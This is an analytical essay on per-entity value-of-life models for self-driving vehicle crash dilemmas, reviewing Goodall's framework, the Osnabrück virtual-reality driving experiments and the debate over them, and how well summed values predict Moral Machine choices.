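# Limits of value-of-life models of moral decisions for self-driving vehicles

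## What a per-entity value model is and what it assumes

Much of the writing on the ethics of self-driving vehicles concerns an extreme case, the crash dilemma, in which a collision is certain and only who or what the vehicle hits is undecided. A per-entity value model, or value-of-life model, is one proposal for settling crash dilemmas. It gives each kind of person, animal or object one fixed number, adds up the numbers on each side, and spares the side with the higher total. Psychologists use such models to predict what people would choose, and some researchers have proposed them for the vehicle's own decision software.

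In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall gave an early statement of the problem these models try to solve. He argued that automated vehicles will crash even when every part of them works, that some decisions before a crash are moral ones, and that there is "no obvious way" to encode human morals in software. Programmers decide how a vehicle will crash months or years ahead, rather than in the moment as a human driver does.

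His main example, adapted from the writer Gary Marcus, has a vehicle on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. Going off the bridge guarantees a severe crash. Hitting the bus head-on gives a moderate one. Squeezing past on the right works only if the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise the crash is severe. To compare the three paths Goodall wrote down what he called a primitive objective function:

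score of a path = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (severity of the outcome × probability of the outcome on that path)

He thought estimating the probabilities was the hardest technical problem and rating the severities was the hardest moral one, because the ratings put death, injury and property damage on one scale. Fixed rules seemed little better to him. A computer applies rules literally, so a vehicle programmed never to harm a human could not brake hard, because that can give its passengers whiplash.

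In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) separated the task of articulating society's values across a range of situations from that of translating them into terms a computer can use without a human's sense for analogy. A per-entity value model is meant to do both at once. Researchers collect choices, fit a number to each kind of victim, and supply the resulting table. Goodall wanted agreed rules to come first (injury over death, property damage over injury, protection for vulnerable road users), with a numerical metric such as this table used only where the rules gave no answer. As a starting point for the metric, he suggested the value-of-life estimates that doctors use in allocating organs.

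### The two formulas

The first formula gives the value of a side. If a side holds n₁ entities of one kind with value v₁, n₂ of another kind with value v₂, and so on, then

V(side) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

The second formula, the logistic choice rule, turns the difference between two sides into the probability that a person spares side A:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, which rises towards 100 as A's lead grows. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applies this pair of formulas to data from the Moral Machine, an online game that collected about forty million choices between crash victims. The choice rule comes from earlier work by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden. A shorter paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal,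 Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), cites McFadden's proof that the rule follows if individual variation around the summed values has a Weibull distribution.

Suppose an adult has a value of 2.0, a child 2.6 and a dog 0.5. These values are invented for illustration.

| Side A | Side B | V(A) | V(B) | P(spare A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one child | one adult | 2.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| two adults | one child | 4.0 | 2.6 | 80% |
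| one adult and one dog | one child | 2.5 | 2.6 | 48% |
| five dogs | one adult | 2.5 | 2.0 | 62% |

The last row will strike most readers as wrong, and it follows from the arithmetic alone.

Choices between single victims also cannot show how many dogs an adult is worth. If we add 1 to every value in the table, the adult's value becomes 3.0 and the dog's becomes 1.5. Every one-against-one prediction stays the same, because the extra 1 cancels in the subtraction, but it now takes two dogs to balance one adult instead of four. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which fits similar values to the choices of language models, solves this problem by setting the value of "no change" to zero. A traffic experiment can use an empty lane in the same way.

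### Why engineers wanted it

The case for the model is mostly practical. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) contrast their version with deep learning, which often needs millions of human-labelled examples and which critics call a black box. Their model gives weights to features such as "old", "female" or "doctor" and adds them up, so each kind of person still gets one number. As an illustration, they estimated the values held by 99 Danish respondents from 1,287 answers. The results fit on a chart that an outsider can read and dispute.

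A table of values makes a car's preferences visible, which matters because people can then object to them. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, where only long-term crash statistics would reveal it. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) fitted such models to choices in a simulated car in Osnabrück. They thought the models' simplicity might earn public trust, and pointed out that engineers could test a few ages and interpolate the rest. The table is also easy to change. In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) defended their approach by noting that a designer can modify the fitted numbers, drop a factor that the law forbids, or add higher-level rules that take priority.

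### Five assumptions

The simplicity has a price, which is easiest to see with the assumptions written out:

1. Each kind of entity has one number.
2. The number is the same in every situation.
3. The value of a group is the sum of the values of its members (additivity).
4. Each option has one certain outcome.
5. Only the outcome counts, and the way it comes about does not.

Giving each kind of entity a single value forces a strict ranking. It also means that, for any three kinds, the choice rates for two pairs determine the rate for the third. With the invented values, people spare the child over the adult 65 percent of the time and the adult over the dog 82 percent of the time, so they must spare the child over the dog 89 percent of the time. If people's actual rate for that third pair is different, the difference between it and the model's rate is a residual, and adjusting the three values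 to remove it would create a residual in another pair.

Holding the number constant across situations averages over those situations, which may not be harmless. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining people's moral preferences violates the weak Pareto principle, roughly the requirement that if everybody ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too. The paper presents this result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the data are pooled, and as a reason not to combine judgments without regard to context.

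Additivity has its roots in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes act consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest total of good minus bad. If an additive value table gives a dog any positive value, some number of dogs outweighs a human being. The only way to avoid this is to set the dog's value at zero, but then the model treats hitting a dog the same as hitting nothing. The table therefore can't express lexical priority, an ordering in which no amount of a lower good outweighs a higher one. Replacing the straight sum with a logarithmic curve reduces the problem, but enough dogs still outweigh a human being. *Utility Engineering* (2025), another study of values in language models, fits such a curve to the number of units, so that going from one life to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

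The assumption of certain outcomes comes from philosophers' thought experiments, and Goodall objected to it at the outset. He wrote that a trolley problem involves a single decision with known consequences, while a vehicle's decisions have unknown consequences and rest on uncertain information about its surroundings. More than a decade later, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the objection, crediting it to the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and adds that driving is a continuous problem rather than a sudden choice between two options.

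A defender can multiply each value by a probability, as Goodall's formula does. Sütfeld and colleagues had this in mind when they asked how a vehicle should choose between killing a dog almost certainly and taking a 5 percent risk of injuring a human. If the risk to the human is death instead of injury, the invented values give an expected loss of 0.5 for the dog and 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.1 for the adult. The vehicle therefore endangers the adult, and would do so up to a 25 percent chance of death. Adding 1 to every value raises that limit to 50 percent. An arbitrary constant that made no difference to single-victim choices therefore changes how much risk the vehicle imposes on a person to save a dog.

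People clearly do care how an outcome comes about. Many who would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though the number of deaths is the same. The table has no entry for pushing, for who broke the traffic rules, or for who has already paid for protection. Goodall illustrates the last with a motorcyclist who becomes the preferred target because he wears a helmet.

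### Describing choices and prescribing them

A per-entity value model can be used to predict what people choose (description) or to set out what a vehicle should do (prescription). A model that fits people's choices perfectly can still be a bad guide for a vehicle. The formulas look the same in both uses, which is probably why writers move from description to prescription without saying so.

Goodall warned that methods that learn from human behaviour may pick up behaviour that is realistic but not ethical. For example, a driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself. Keeling (2017), in *Commentary*, argued that the way people allocate harm does not entail that vehicles ought to allocate it the same way. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives a worse example, in which a culture places less value on members of an ethnic minority. An accurate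 model of that culture would build the bias into its vehicles. The designer can leave ethnicity out, but that is the designer's own ethical decision, and the table then no longer describes the culture.

A descriptive model also differs from a vehicle's policy because it outputs probabilities. Hardly anybody wants a vehicle that picks its victims at random, so the designer has it choose the option with the higher total every time. In the invented example, a 65 percent tendency to spare the child becomes a policy of sparing the child in all such cases, which does not reflect the other 35 percent of choices.

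Someone also has to decide whose values the vehicle will use. Kim and colleagues left open how to combine individual values into one decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective consent, follows their method and treats each country as a voter with 24 weights learned from Moral Machine answers. In one version, each country approves the 20, 30 or 40 percent of candidate policies that score highest on its weights. The data don't determine that threshold or whether each country should get one vote.

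In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) explicitly separated the two uses. For 200 scenarios with an unavoidable collision, they recorded the action prescribed by a rule of minimising pedestrian casualties. Separately, two people with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of vehicle trajectories and picked the more ethical one. The logistic choice rule turned those picks into a reward for a simulated driving agent. The agent matched the casualty-minimising action in only 42.5 percent of test scenarios, while always swerving left would have matched it in half of the full set. In about half of the scenarios the agent chose self-sacrifice, a choice the authors say their raters had rewarded. The authors accept that two raters cannot show what people in general prefer, and a reward learned from so little data may have distorted even those two raters' preferences.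 The design is still right, because it measures the gap between prescription and preference, which a single fitted table would have hidden.

### When a model stops being per-entity

Researchers who fit these models know that situations matter, and they usually add context terms, extra quantities that depend on the situation and not on who is at risk. Agrawal and colleagues extend the value of a side like this:

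V(side) = (sum of the entities' values) + (sum of the context terms that apply to that side)

They use two such terms. One penalises a side if saving it requires the vehicle to swerve. This captures omission bias, the preference for an outcome that results from not intervening. The other penalises pedestrians who are crossing illegally.

The example again uses the invented child and adult, now with an invented swerve penalty of 0.8. If the vehicle is heading for the adult, saving the adult requires a swerve, and the probability of sparing the child is 80 percent. If it is heading for the child, the probability is 45 percent. A pure per-entity value model must predict 65 percent in both cases, because the same two people are at risk. A model can therefore be tested by changing only the situation and keeping the victims the same. If its prediction changes, it depends on something other than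 the values.

Many published models are not pure by this test. Kim and colleagues count the pedestrians who cross on red, and Sütfeld and colleagues include the starting lane. Adding such features is good modelling practice and a fair response to a case the table gets wrong, but it means giving up the claim that the entities' values are enough. If the larger model predicts better, the improvement comes from the added terms.

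Someone also has to think of each added term, the vehicle's sensors have to detect what it represents, and someone has to defend its weight if the model is meant to prescribe decisions. Terms that simply add are the easiest to include. If illegal crossing should count for less when the pedestrian is a child, the model needs an interaction between the two, which gives the child one value on a green light and another on red. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that a naive description of the Moral Machine dilemmas already allows more than 11,000 three-way interactions. A model with even a small share of those would be unreadable and difficult to fit.

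## The Osnabrück driving experiment and the dispute over it

The clearest experimental support for assigning each victim a single value comes from Osnabrück University in Germany. Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people drive a virtual car and recorded what they chose to hit. When participants had four seconds to decide, a model with one value per obstacle predicted more than 90 percent of their choices, and the researchers concluded that such models could work in real vehicles. The percentage is accurate, but most of the correct predictions were for choices that hardly anyone finds difficult, such as whether to hit an object or a person.

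### How the experiment worked

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove down a two-lane suburban road. Two obstacles came out of fog, one in each lane, and participants used the arrow keys to choose a lane and therefore which obstacle to hit. The car had no brake, and the keys stopped working about 15 metres before impact. The screen faded to black just before the collision.

The researchers used 17 obstacles (inanimate objects, animals, single humans and groups) and an empty lane as a control, making 153 possible pairings. Each participant completed nine trials in the slow condition, with four seconds to decide, and nine in the fast condition, with one second. Most participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and 76 of the 105 were men. The researchers excluded four people, leaving 101 participants and 909 trials per condition, or about six for each pairing.

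Three of the four excluded people were outliers who chose the opposite of the model's prediction in more than half of their trials. Removing people because they disagree with a model makes the model look more accurate, though only slightly here. If every slow choice by those three were counted as a wrong prediction, the accuracy of the model with one value per obstacle would fall from 91.6 to about 89 percent.

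### Three models of the same choices

Sütfeld and colleagues fitted three models to these choices. All three use the logistic choice rule and include two extra terms, one for the lane in which the car started and one for any general preference for left or right. They differ in how they represent the obstacles:

- The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 pairings, such as boy against woman, which makes 155 parameters with the two lane terms. No obstacle has a value of its own, so this is not a per-entity value model. The authors used it as a benchmark.
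- The obstacle model has one value for each of the 17 obstacles and the empty lane, and 20 parameters in all. This is the value-of-life model proper.
- The cluster model has one value per category and seven parameters. The authors grouped the obstacles by how often participants spared them. In the slow condition the best grouping matched five everyday categories exactly: empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups.

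To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted each model to nine tenths of the trials, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. They also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 s | BIC, 4 s | Accuracy, 1 s | BIC, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
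| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 1349.1 | 78.8% | 1563.6 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 556.8 | 80.8% | 770.8 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 497.2 | 80.5% | 691.4 |
| Cluster, no left–right term | 6 | 91.2% | 491.9 | 80.5% | 684.7 |
| Cluster, no lane terms | 5 | 86.4% | 499.8 | 82.3% | 679.1 |

The authors predicted that a single scale of values "fully captures the complexities of pairwise comparisons", and they considered this confirmed because the obstacle model performed better than the pairing model. They also predicted that differences within a category, for example between people of different ages, would matter. They rejected this prediction because the cluster model did about as well with far fewer parameters.

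### What the 91 percent consists of

The single-scale model's lead over the pairing model is weak evidence that one scale is enough to describe people's preferences. The pairing model estimates each of its 153 numbers from about six choices, so it fits a good deal of noise and could have predicted worse even if those preferences were too complicated for a single scale. The comparison shows only that one value per obstacle predicts better with 909 trials, which is a much weaker claim than "fully captures".

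The mix of trials matters more. The empty lane is a category by itself, and the 17 obstacles fall into the other four. At most 125 of the 153 pairings crossed categories, which would happen if those four were as equal in size as possible (5, 4, 4 and 4). The obstacles named in the article include at least four animals (dog, goat, boar and deer), three single humans, two objects and two groups, so at least 103 pairings crossed categories. Between 67 and 82 percent of the pairings were therefore across categories, such as a goat against a woman.

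People agree about nearly all of those, and a rough calculation shows how accurate this agreement can make a model. The calculation uses the equal split and assumes that people always spare the higher category unless they press the wrong key. The rate of such mistakes can be estimated from trials with an empty lane, since nobody hits the only obstacle on purpose. In the slow condition, it was 2.8 percent. When both obstacles are in the same category, the cluster model's prediction depends almost entirely on the starting lane, and the fitted coefficient of 0.47 gives a 62 percent chance that the driver stays in it. The expected accuracy is then 0.82 × 97.2 + 0.18 × 62, or about 91 percent. This matches the published score, even though the model gives a boy, a man and a woman the same value.

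Choices between two people were a small part of the experiment. If the human category had five members, 10 of the 153 pairings would set one person against another, which is about 60 of the 909 slow trials. A model that guessed on all of them would be about three percentage points less accurate than one that got them all right. Overall accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model predicts the choices that make crash dilemmas controversial.

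Participants valued members of the same category differently, but the experiment had too few trials to measure those differences precisely. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they saw all humans as equal. The obstacle model gave the boy a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12, which means a 65.5 percent chance of sparing the boy. With 909 trials, the standard BIC formula adds about 6.8 points per parameter, so the obstacle model's 13 extra parameters raise its penalty by 89 points. Before that penalty, it fits the slow choices 29 points better than the cluster model does, and chance alone would produce so large a gap in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. In the fast condition the gap is 9 points, which chance could easily produce.

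A follow-up with more choices between people, *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), found such differences easily. Its two studies had 85 and 93 usable participants, and the second left out animals to allow more trials with humans on both sides. Across the conditions, participants spared children in about 90 percent of cases, female figures in about 60 percent and the elderly in about 10 percent. The cluster model that performed best in 2017 would have predicted a split close to 50-50 between any two of these people.

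The 2017 experiment also did not test whether a group's value equals the sum of its members' values (additivity). The analysis fitted a value to each group directly, as if the group were a single obstacle, so this check was not needed.

### Men, goats and the starting lane

Some of the fitted values do not match what participants did. The obstacle model gave the man a slightly higher value than the woman (2.12 against 1.79) and so predicted that participants would sacrifice him in 41.8 percent of direct choices between the two. In the slow condition, they sacrificed him in four out of five of these choices.

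This may be noise, since four or more out of five would still happen about one time in ten if the true rate were 41.8 percent. Sütfeld and colleagues asked readers to be cautious about it. But the model could plausibly be wrong here, because the man's value depends on all of his roughly 100 appearances, most of them against objects, animals or groups, where a few wrong key presses can raise or lower it. The direct comparisons are more relevant, and other evidence supports them. The follow-up studies found a clear preference for sparing women, and in an earlier trolley simulation participants sacrificed the man in about 58 percent of cases. In the fast condition participants spared the man in four of seven trials. Sütfeld and colleagues speculated that the wish to give a socially approved answer needs time to take effect, but five trials and seven trials are too few to support that.

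In the slow condition, the pairing model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. This cycle is very probably due to chance. If people were indifferent between three animals and chance decided each pairing, a cycle would appear one time in four, and any four animals contain four such trios. A real cycle would directly refute the per-entity model, because no set of single values can reproduce one.

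The starting lane affected participants' choices in this sample. Adding it to the cluster model raised accuracy in the slow condition from 86.4 to 91.2 percent and improved the BIC by 8 points despite the extra parameter. The paper describes this omission bias as rather small because the differences between categories are far larger, but the bias is substantial in choices between two people. Combining its coefficient with the obstacle values gives a rough estimate that participants would spare the boy over the man 75 percent of the time if the car was already heading for the man, but only 54 percent of the time if it was heading for the boy. In choices between the man and the woman, the starting lane would determine which one the majority spared.

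The best model of the slow choices therefore needs this context term, but it is less certain how robust the effect is. Sütfeld and colleagues found an omission bias in the first of their 2019 studies, but the second was inconclusive. In both, the bias was much weaker than the effects of age and gender.

### One second to decide

With one second instead of four, participants hit the only obstacle on the road in 12.0 percent of the relevant trials, and the range of fitted values shrank by half. Separate sets of values fit the slow and fast choices significantly better than a single set (p = 0.037). Sütfeld and colleagues argued that if people are this inconsistent when they expect a dilemma and have a full second to respond, an algorithm may be preferable to a human under time pressure.

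The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether people's moral preferences had weakened or people had made more mistakes. Mistakes alone would account for most of the change. Someone who presses the wrong key 2.8 percent of the time can spare the preferred obstacle at most 97.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 3.5 between the two obstacles' values. With 12 percent mistakes, the limit is 88 percent and the difference falls to 2.0, a reduction of more than 40 percent without any change in moral preferences. Participants changed lanes more often in the fast condition (1.04 times per trial against 0.82) rather than freezing, and the omission bias disappeared.

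The follow-up had similar results. When Sütfeld and colleagues cut the response time to between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, the effect of age weakened, and the effect of gender probably did too. A four-second limit made no systematic difference compared with unlimited time, and people with no limit gave 72 to 82 percent of their answers within four seconds anyway.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a harsher test in which 32 drivers in a simulator had two seconds to react. When there were five pedestrians on one side and one on the other, only 43 percent steered towards the one. Even in a version where the other side was empty, only 62.5 percent avoided the five. Nobody prefers to hit five people for no reason, so the second result must reflect a failure to steer, and the first probably does too. Findings like these are a good argument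 for automatic emergency control, but they do not show which values such a system should use.

### From a virtual road to a real car

Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their experiment. They did not vary the probability or severity of a collision, and they left open how a model should treat groups. Participants could not sacrifice themselves. The experiment also left out fairness, which the researchers illustrated with one person standing on the sidewalk and another who has carelessly stepped into the street. They conceded that four seconds without a brake is implausible, that each obstacle had only one 3D figure, whose looks may have affected the choices, and that measuring a society's moral judgment would require a larger and more balanced sample.

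The discussion accordingly presents the study as a starting point, not a finished model for self-driving cars. A few paragraphs later, the conclusion calls value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars". These statements are hard to reconcile. In traffic, a vehicle can almost always brake, and it can rarely predict with certainty what will happen in either lane.

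The authors reply that a regression model can include further factors, such as the probability of injury. That is true, but someone would have to measure how much weight people give to probability, which this experiment did not do. Their suggestion of testing a few ages and interpolating the rest has a similar problem. Interpolation needs dependable values for individual ages, and the values within the human category did not improve the predictions.

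### Keeling's two objections

The philosopher Keeling disputed the inference from the experiment's results to a proposal for self-driving vehicles. He first criticized the statement that our ethical intuitions contain "no ground truth" that holds regardless of context. He read this as particularism, a position he credits to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, on which no set of general principles settles what is right and we have to judge case by case. Psychologists have shown that people's intuitions change with context. Keeling argued that particularism does not follow from this evidence, and that the proposal for vehicles depends on that inference.

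He is right about the inference. Intuitions could vary because people misapply a correct general principle, and a general principle can itself mention context, for example by giving priority to anyone on a sidewalk. But the proposal doesn't need particularism. Sütfeld and colleagues replied that they had been discussing behaviour and intuitions, and that context dependence was only a reason to study people in a realistic setting. The reply succeeds on this point, because a firm believer in general principles could run the same experiment for the same reason.

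It does soften their original claim about what designers ought to do, which was that any ethical decision system "should be based on human decisions made in the same context". It also creates a difficulty for value-of-life models that neither side raised. If moral judgments depend heavily on context, values from a two-lane road, with no brake and nobody at fault, are valid only for that situation. A vehicle could not apply them at a pedestrian crossing without new data.

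Keeling's second objection concerns the step from describing how people decide to prescribing how vehicles should decide. Either the authors had inferred an "ought" from an "is", which is invalid, or they had assumed that human snap judgments determine the right action in a crash, which he doubted they could defend. He argued that we can expect better decisions from engineers, who have time to reflect, than from drivers in an emergency, who can't think critically. He suggested starting from an established moral theory such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject). Even a vehicle that improves its decisions through machine learning would need such a starting point, he argued, because it needs principles to begin with.

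Sütfeld and colleagues disputed the premise about snap judgments. They thought the surprising consistency of participants who had four seconds to decide was at odds with a breakdown of critical thinking. The later finding that unlimited time changes little supports them on the facts. But consistency is a poor test of quality, since a whole sample can share a prejudice, and most of the consistency in 2017 came from choices between categories. Sütfeld and colleagues also described the slow and fast results as "qualitatively similar", although a year earlier they had argued that the fast ones showed how badly people cope with quick moral decisions.

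They next argued that real situations vary continuously, in ways that rigid categories cannot capture, so a vehicle needs some kind of probabilistic model. This is a good argument for weighing factors such as risk and speed, but it gives no particular support to assigning a fixed value to each kind of victim.

They also objected that philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, and that utilitarianism would sacrifice innocent bystanders and steer towards cyclists who wear helmets, and does not specify how to measure harm. These are fair complaints against Keeling, who named two theories that conflict in the cases at issue. But disagreement among philosophers doesn't make a survey authoritative, and a value table has the same defects. It has no entry for being a bystander, and the experiment that was supposed to supply its numbers did not measure the severity of harm.

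The most convincing part of the reply is the more modest role it gives to data. Sütfeld and colleagues denied that they wanted cars to copy human behaviour without reflection. Experiments can supply starting values for designers to adjust, show where a theory conflicts with common intuitions, and draw attention to things that theories leave out, such as the value of animals. Designers still need a separate moral or legal judgment to decide which numbers to keep, so none of this derives an "ought" from an "is". But this is also a retreat, because if designers have to correct the values using rules from elsewhere, fitting people's choices is no longer enough to make the values suitable for a car. Keeling's second objection therefore holds against the 2017 conclusion, but much less against the later position of Sütfeld and colleagues.

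### Groups, posture and sidewalks

By then the Osnabrück group had begun to fill some of the gaps. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analysed the choices of 189 people in a similar virtual car. The car moved at 36 km/h, and participants had four seconds to decide. All the figures on the road were male, so that their gender could not affect the results.

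When one adult stood in one lane and two or more in the other, almost everybody spared the larger group. Of the 189 participants, seven hit the larger group when it had two people, twelve when it had four, and seven when it had six. The paper describes sparing the larger group as acting for the "quantitative greater good".

That supports counting lives, but it is weaker support for adding values. In an additive model with the logistic choice rule, the result for two against one implies that an adult has a value of about 3.3. Four against one would then give a difference of 9.8, and fewer than one participant in 10,000 should hit the four, but 12 out of 189 did. A constant rate of mistakes would explain the flat pattern under the additive model, but it would explain it equally well under a simple rule of sparing the larger group. The two can't be distinguished using only groups of identical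 adults.

Participants also spared children over adults and adults over the elderly. To check that they weren't just responding to height, Faulhaber and colleagues added a kneeling adult who was as tall as the child. Participants still favored the child. But they also hit the standing adult more often than the kneeling one, which a per-entity value model has trouble explaining, because a man's value should not change when he kneels. A defender of the model could list "kneeling adult" as a separate kind of entity, but the table of values would then grow each time a situation matters. A defender could also explain the choice by the greater risk of fatal injury to someone who is kneeling, but the table doesn't include risk.

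In the sidewalk trials, the researchers put one adult on the sidewalk and two to seven on the street. The car always started on the street, and most participants drove onto the sidewalk to save the larger number, especially when at least three people were on the street. The researchers were surprised at how little the sidewalk seemed to matter.

However, their design could not have detected a moderate effect. In an additive model, a driver who kills one person on the sidewalk to save two on the street shows that the sidewalk's protection is worth less than one adult life. It could be worth nearly that much, enough to decide every choice between one adult on the street and one on the sidewalk, but the experiment had no such trial. Participants also had no reason to think that the people on the street were at fault. The result doesn't settle the question of fairness that the 2017 article raised.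 Most participants also spared children on the street at the expense of adults on the sidewalk.

In another set of trials, participants could save a group by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do so, even for the smallest groups, and a majority did so to save five or more lives. Some participants said afterwards that they had thought the car was too slow to kill anyone, so they may have been comparing their own death with other people's injuries. If a model treats all outcomes as certain and equally severe, a refusal to drive off the cliff for this reason would wrongly appear as a low value for the people in the group.

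Faulhaber and colleagues offered their results as a guideline for automated vehicles, but their conclusion was more hesitant than the one from 2017. They questioned whether machines should imitate people merely to please customers, and mentioned the naturalistic fallacy, which is close to Keeling's second objection. They also noted that German law forbids weighing one human life against another.

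### Text against virtual reality

Wearing a headset might have affected the choices. In earlier work on the footbridge dilemma, about 10 percent of people who read a description said they would push the man, while up to 70 percent of those in virtual reality pushed him. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore compared different ways of presenting traffic dilemmas. Participants saw either a realistic street or text on a grey background, and they either wore a headset and had a time limit or used an ordinary monitor with no time limit.

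The presentation made little difference. The main exception was the elderly, whom participants in the second study valued more highly on the realistic street than in the text version. The researchers suggested that the word "elderly" may reduce a person to their age, or that participants may have had trouble telling the older figures from the other adults. On either explanation, the value reported for an old person depends partly on the presentation.

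This supports using cheap surveys, including the Moral Machine, because it suggests that people express much the same preferences in response to a drawing or a sentence as they do in an expensive simulator. It is weaker evidence that their preferences would be the same in real traffic, because every condition posed the same problem, with two lanes, an unavoidable collision and no information about how it came about. The researchers wrote that fairness and crash severity still needed study. They also found that participants agreed closely about sparing women but differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to age, so a single value for a child averages over that disagreement.

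### A later verdict

In their 2025 review, Pucci and Gagliardi view the original experiment favourably. They report that simple value-of-life models predicted the decisions accurately and see potential for using such models in vehicles. Their summary omits the finding that a model with seven parameters did as well as one with twenty. It also lists a preference for the young over the old among the 2017 findings, although Sütfeld and colleagues had rejected their own hypothesis about differences within categories. The later Osnabrück studies are much better evidence for an age preference.

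The review is more critical of the experiment's realism. It relays an objection that participants did not know why they were in the car, steered with a keyboard, and heard an artificial tone counting down the time to decide. The first-person view and seated position counted in the experiment's favour. Pucci and Gagliardi also complain that research in this field focuses too much on trolley-style driving scenes and that the studies differ too much in design to compare easily.

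Some other work they cover addresses what the 2017 experiment omitted. In one series of experiments, participants decided whether an automated vehicle should swerve into a wall, endangering the driver, or continue towards five pedestrians. They became less willing to swerve as the risk to the driver rose, and more willing as the risk to the pedestrians rose. Weighting the values by probability, as in Goodall's formula, would accommodate this. In the last experiment, the researchers told participants what other drivers had chosen, and people who believed that others had put the pedestrians first were more likely to do the same. The driver and the five pedestrians had not changed, so the values attached to them cannot explain the shift.

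## The Moral Machine data and what added-up values fail to predict

The Osnabrück experiments were too small to show whether a victim's value stays the same across situations, or whether the values of several victims can be added together. The Moral Machine has enough data to test both. Summed values predict about 72 percent of participants' choices, and some of the errors would remain whatever values were assigned to the victims.

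### What the website asked

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected on a website they had launched in June 2016. Each visitor saw two drawings of an accident. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The 20 characters included a man, a girl, a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

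Each Moral Machine session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six contrasts twice each: male and female, young and old, fit and large, high and low status, human and pet, and more lives and fewer. The site also randomised which group the car was heading for, whether one group sat inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anybody saw the same one twice.

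For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups were similarly strong. Visitors spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult. The averages differed by region, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan.

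These averages are good for comparing countries, but they can't show whether a girl's advantage is the same in every situation, as a per-entity value model assumes.

### Values, rules and a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues, who published their longer paper in a journal in 2020, tested that assumption on 15,226,477 of the choices. In each one, an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The researchers fitted each model to about four fifths of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

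Their first model was the per-entity value model, with one number for each of the 20 characters. The second had only the two context terms, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The third combined the first two. Finally, they trained a neural network with 42 inputs: 20 counts for the characters on the left, 20 for those on the right, one for the car's lane and one for the crossing signal.

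| Model | Fitted numbers | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Summed values only | 20 | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 22 | 75.6% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | – | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling for models that don't know who is answering. People disagree about these dilemmas, so such a model can do no better than pick the majority's choice every time. The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because this estimate uses the same answers to find the majority's choice and to score it.

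A model with just two penalties, based on the lane and the signal and not on who the victims are, does surprisingly well, scoring 63.0 percent. In their shorter 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues got the same score with a model that had one value for all humans and another for all animals. That paper used a different sample, of 12,478,340 choices, so the comparison is rough, but the lane and the signal seem to be about as informative as the numbers of people and animals on each side.

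The network's lead over the combined model is only 1.2 points, but it is strong evidence that the combined model misses regularities in people's choices. Both models had the same information. The network was tested on dilemmas that weren't in its training data, so memorising chance patterns in that data wouldn't have helped. The test covered roughly three million choices, so luck can't explain the gap either.

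The network may also have an advantage because it can value a girl differently on the left of the screen than on the right, which the combined model can't do. But an improved choice model with the same restriction later matched the network, so screen position can't account for much of the advantage.

In the 2019 paper, the neural network did worse than the simple models on small samples and overtook them only at around 100,000 choices. In an experiment as small as Osnabrück's, a model that adds up values would have looked best even if people's preferences weren't additive.

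### Looking for errors that aren't noise

The usual way to improve a model is to look for what the cases with the largest residuals have in common. This works badly with millions of different dilemmas, because the largest residuals often come from faults in the data.

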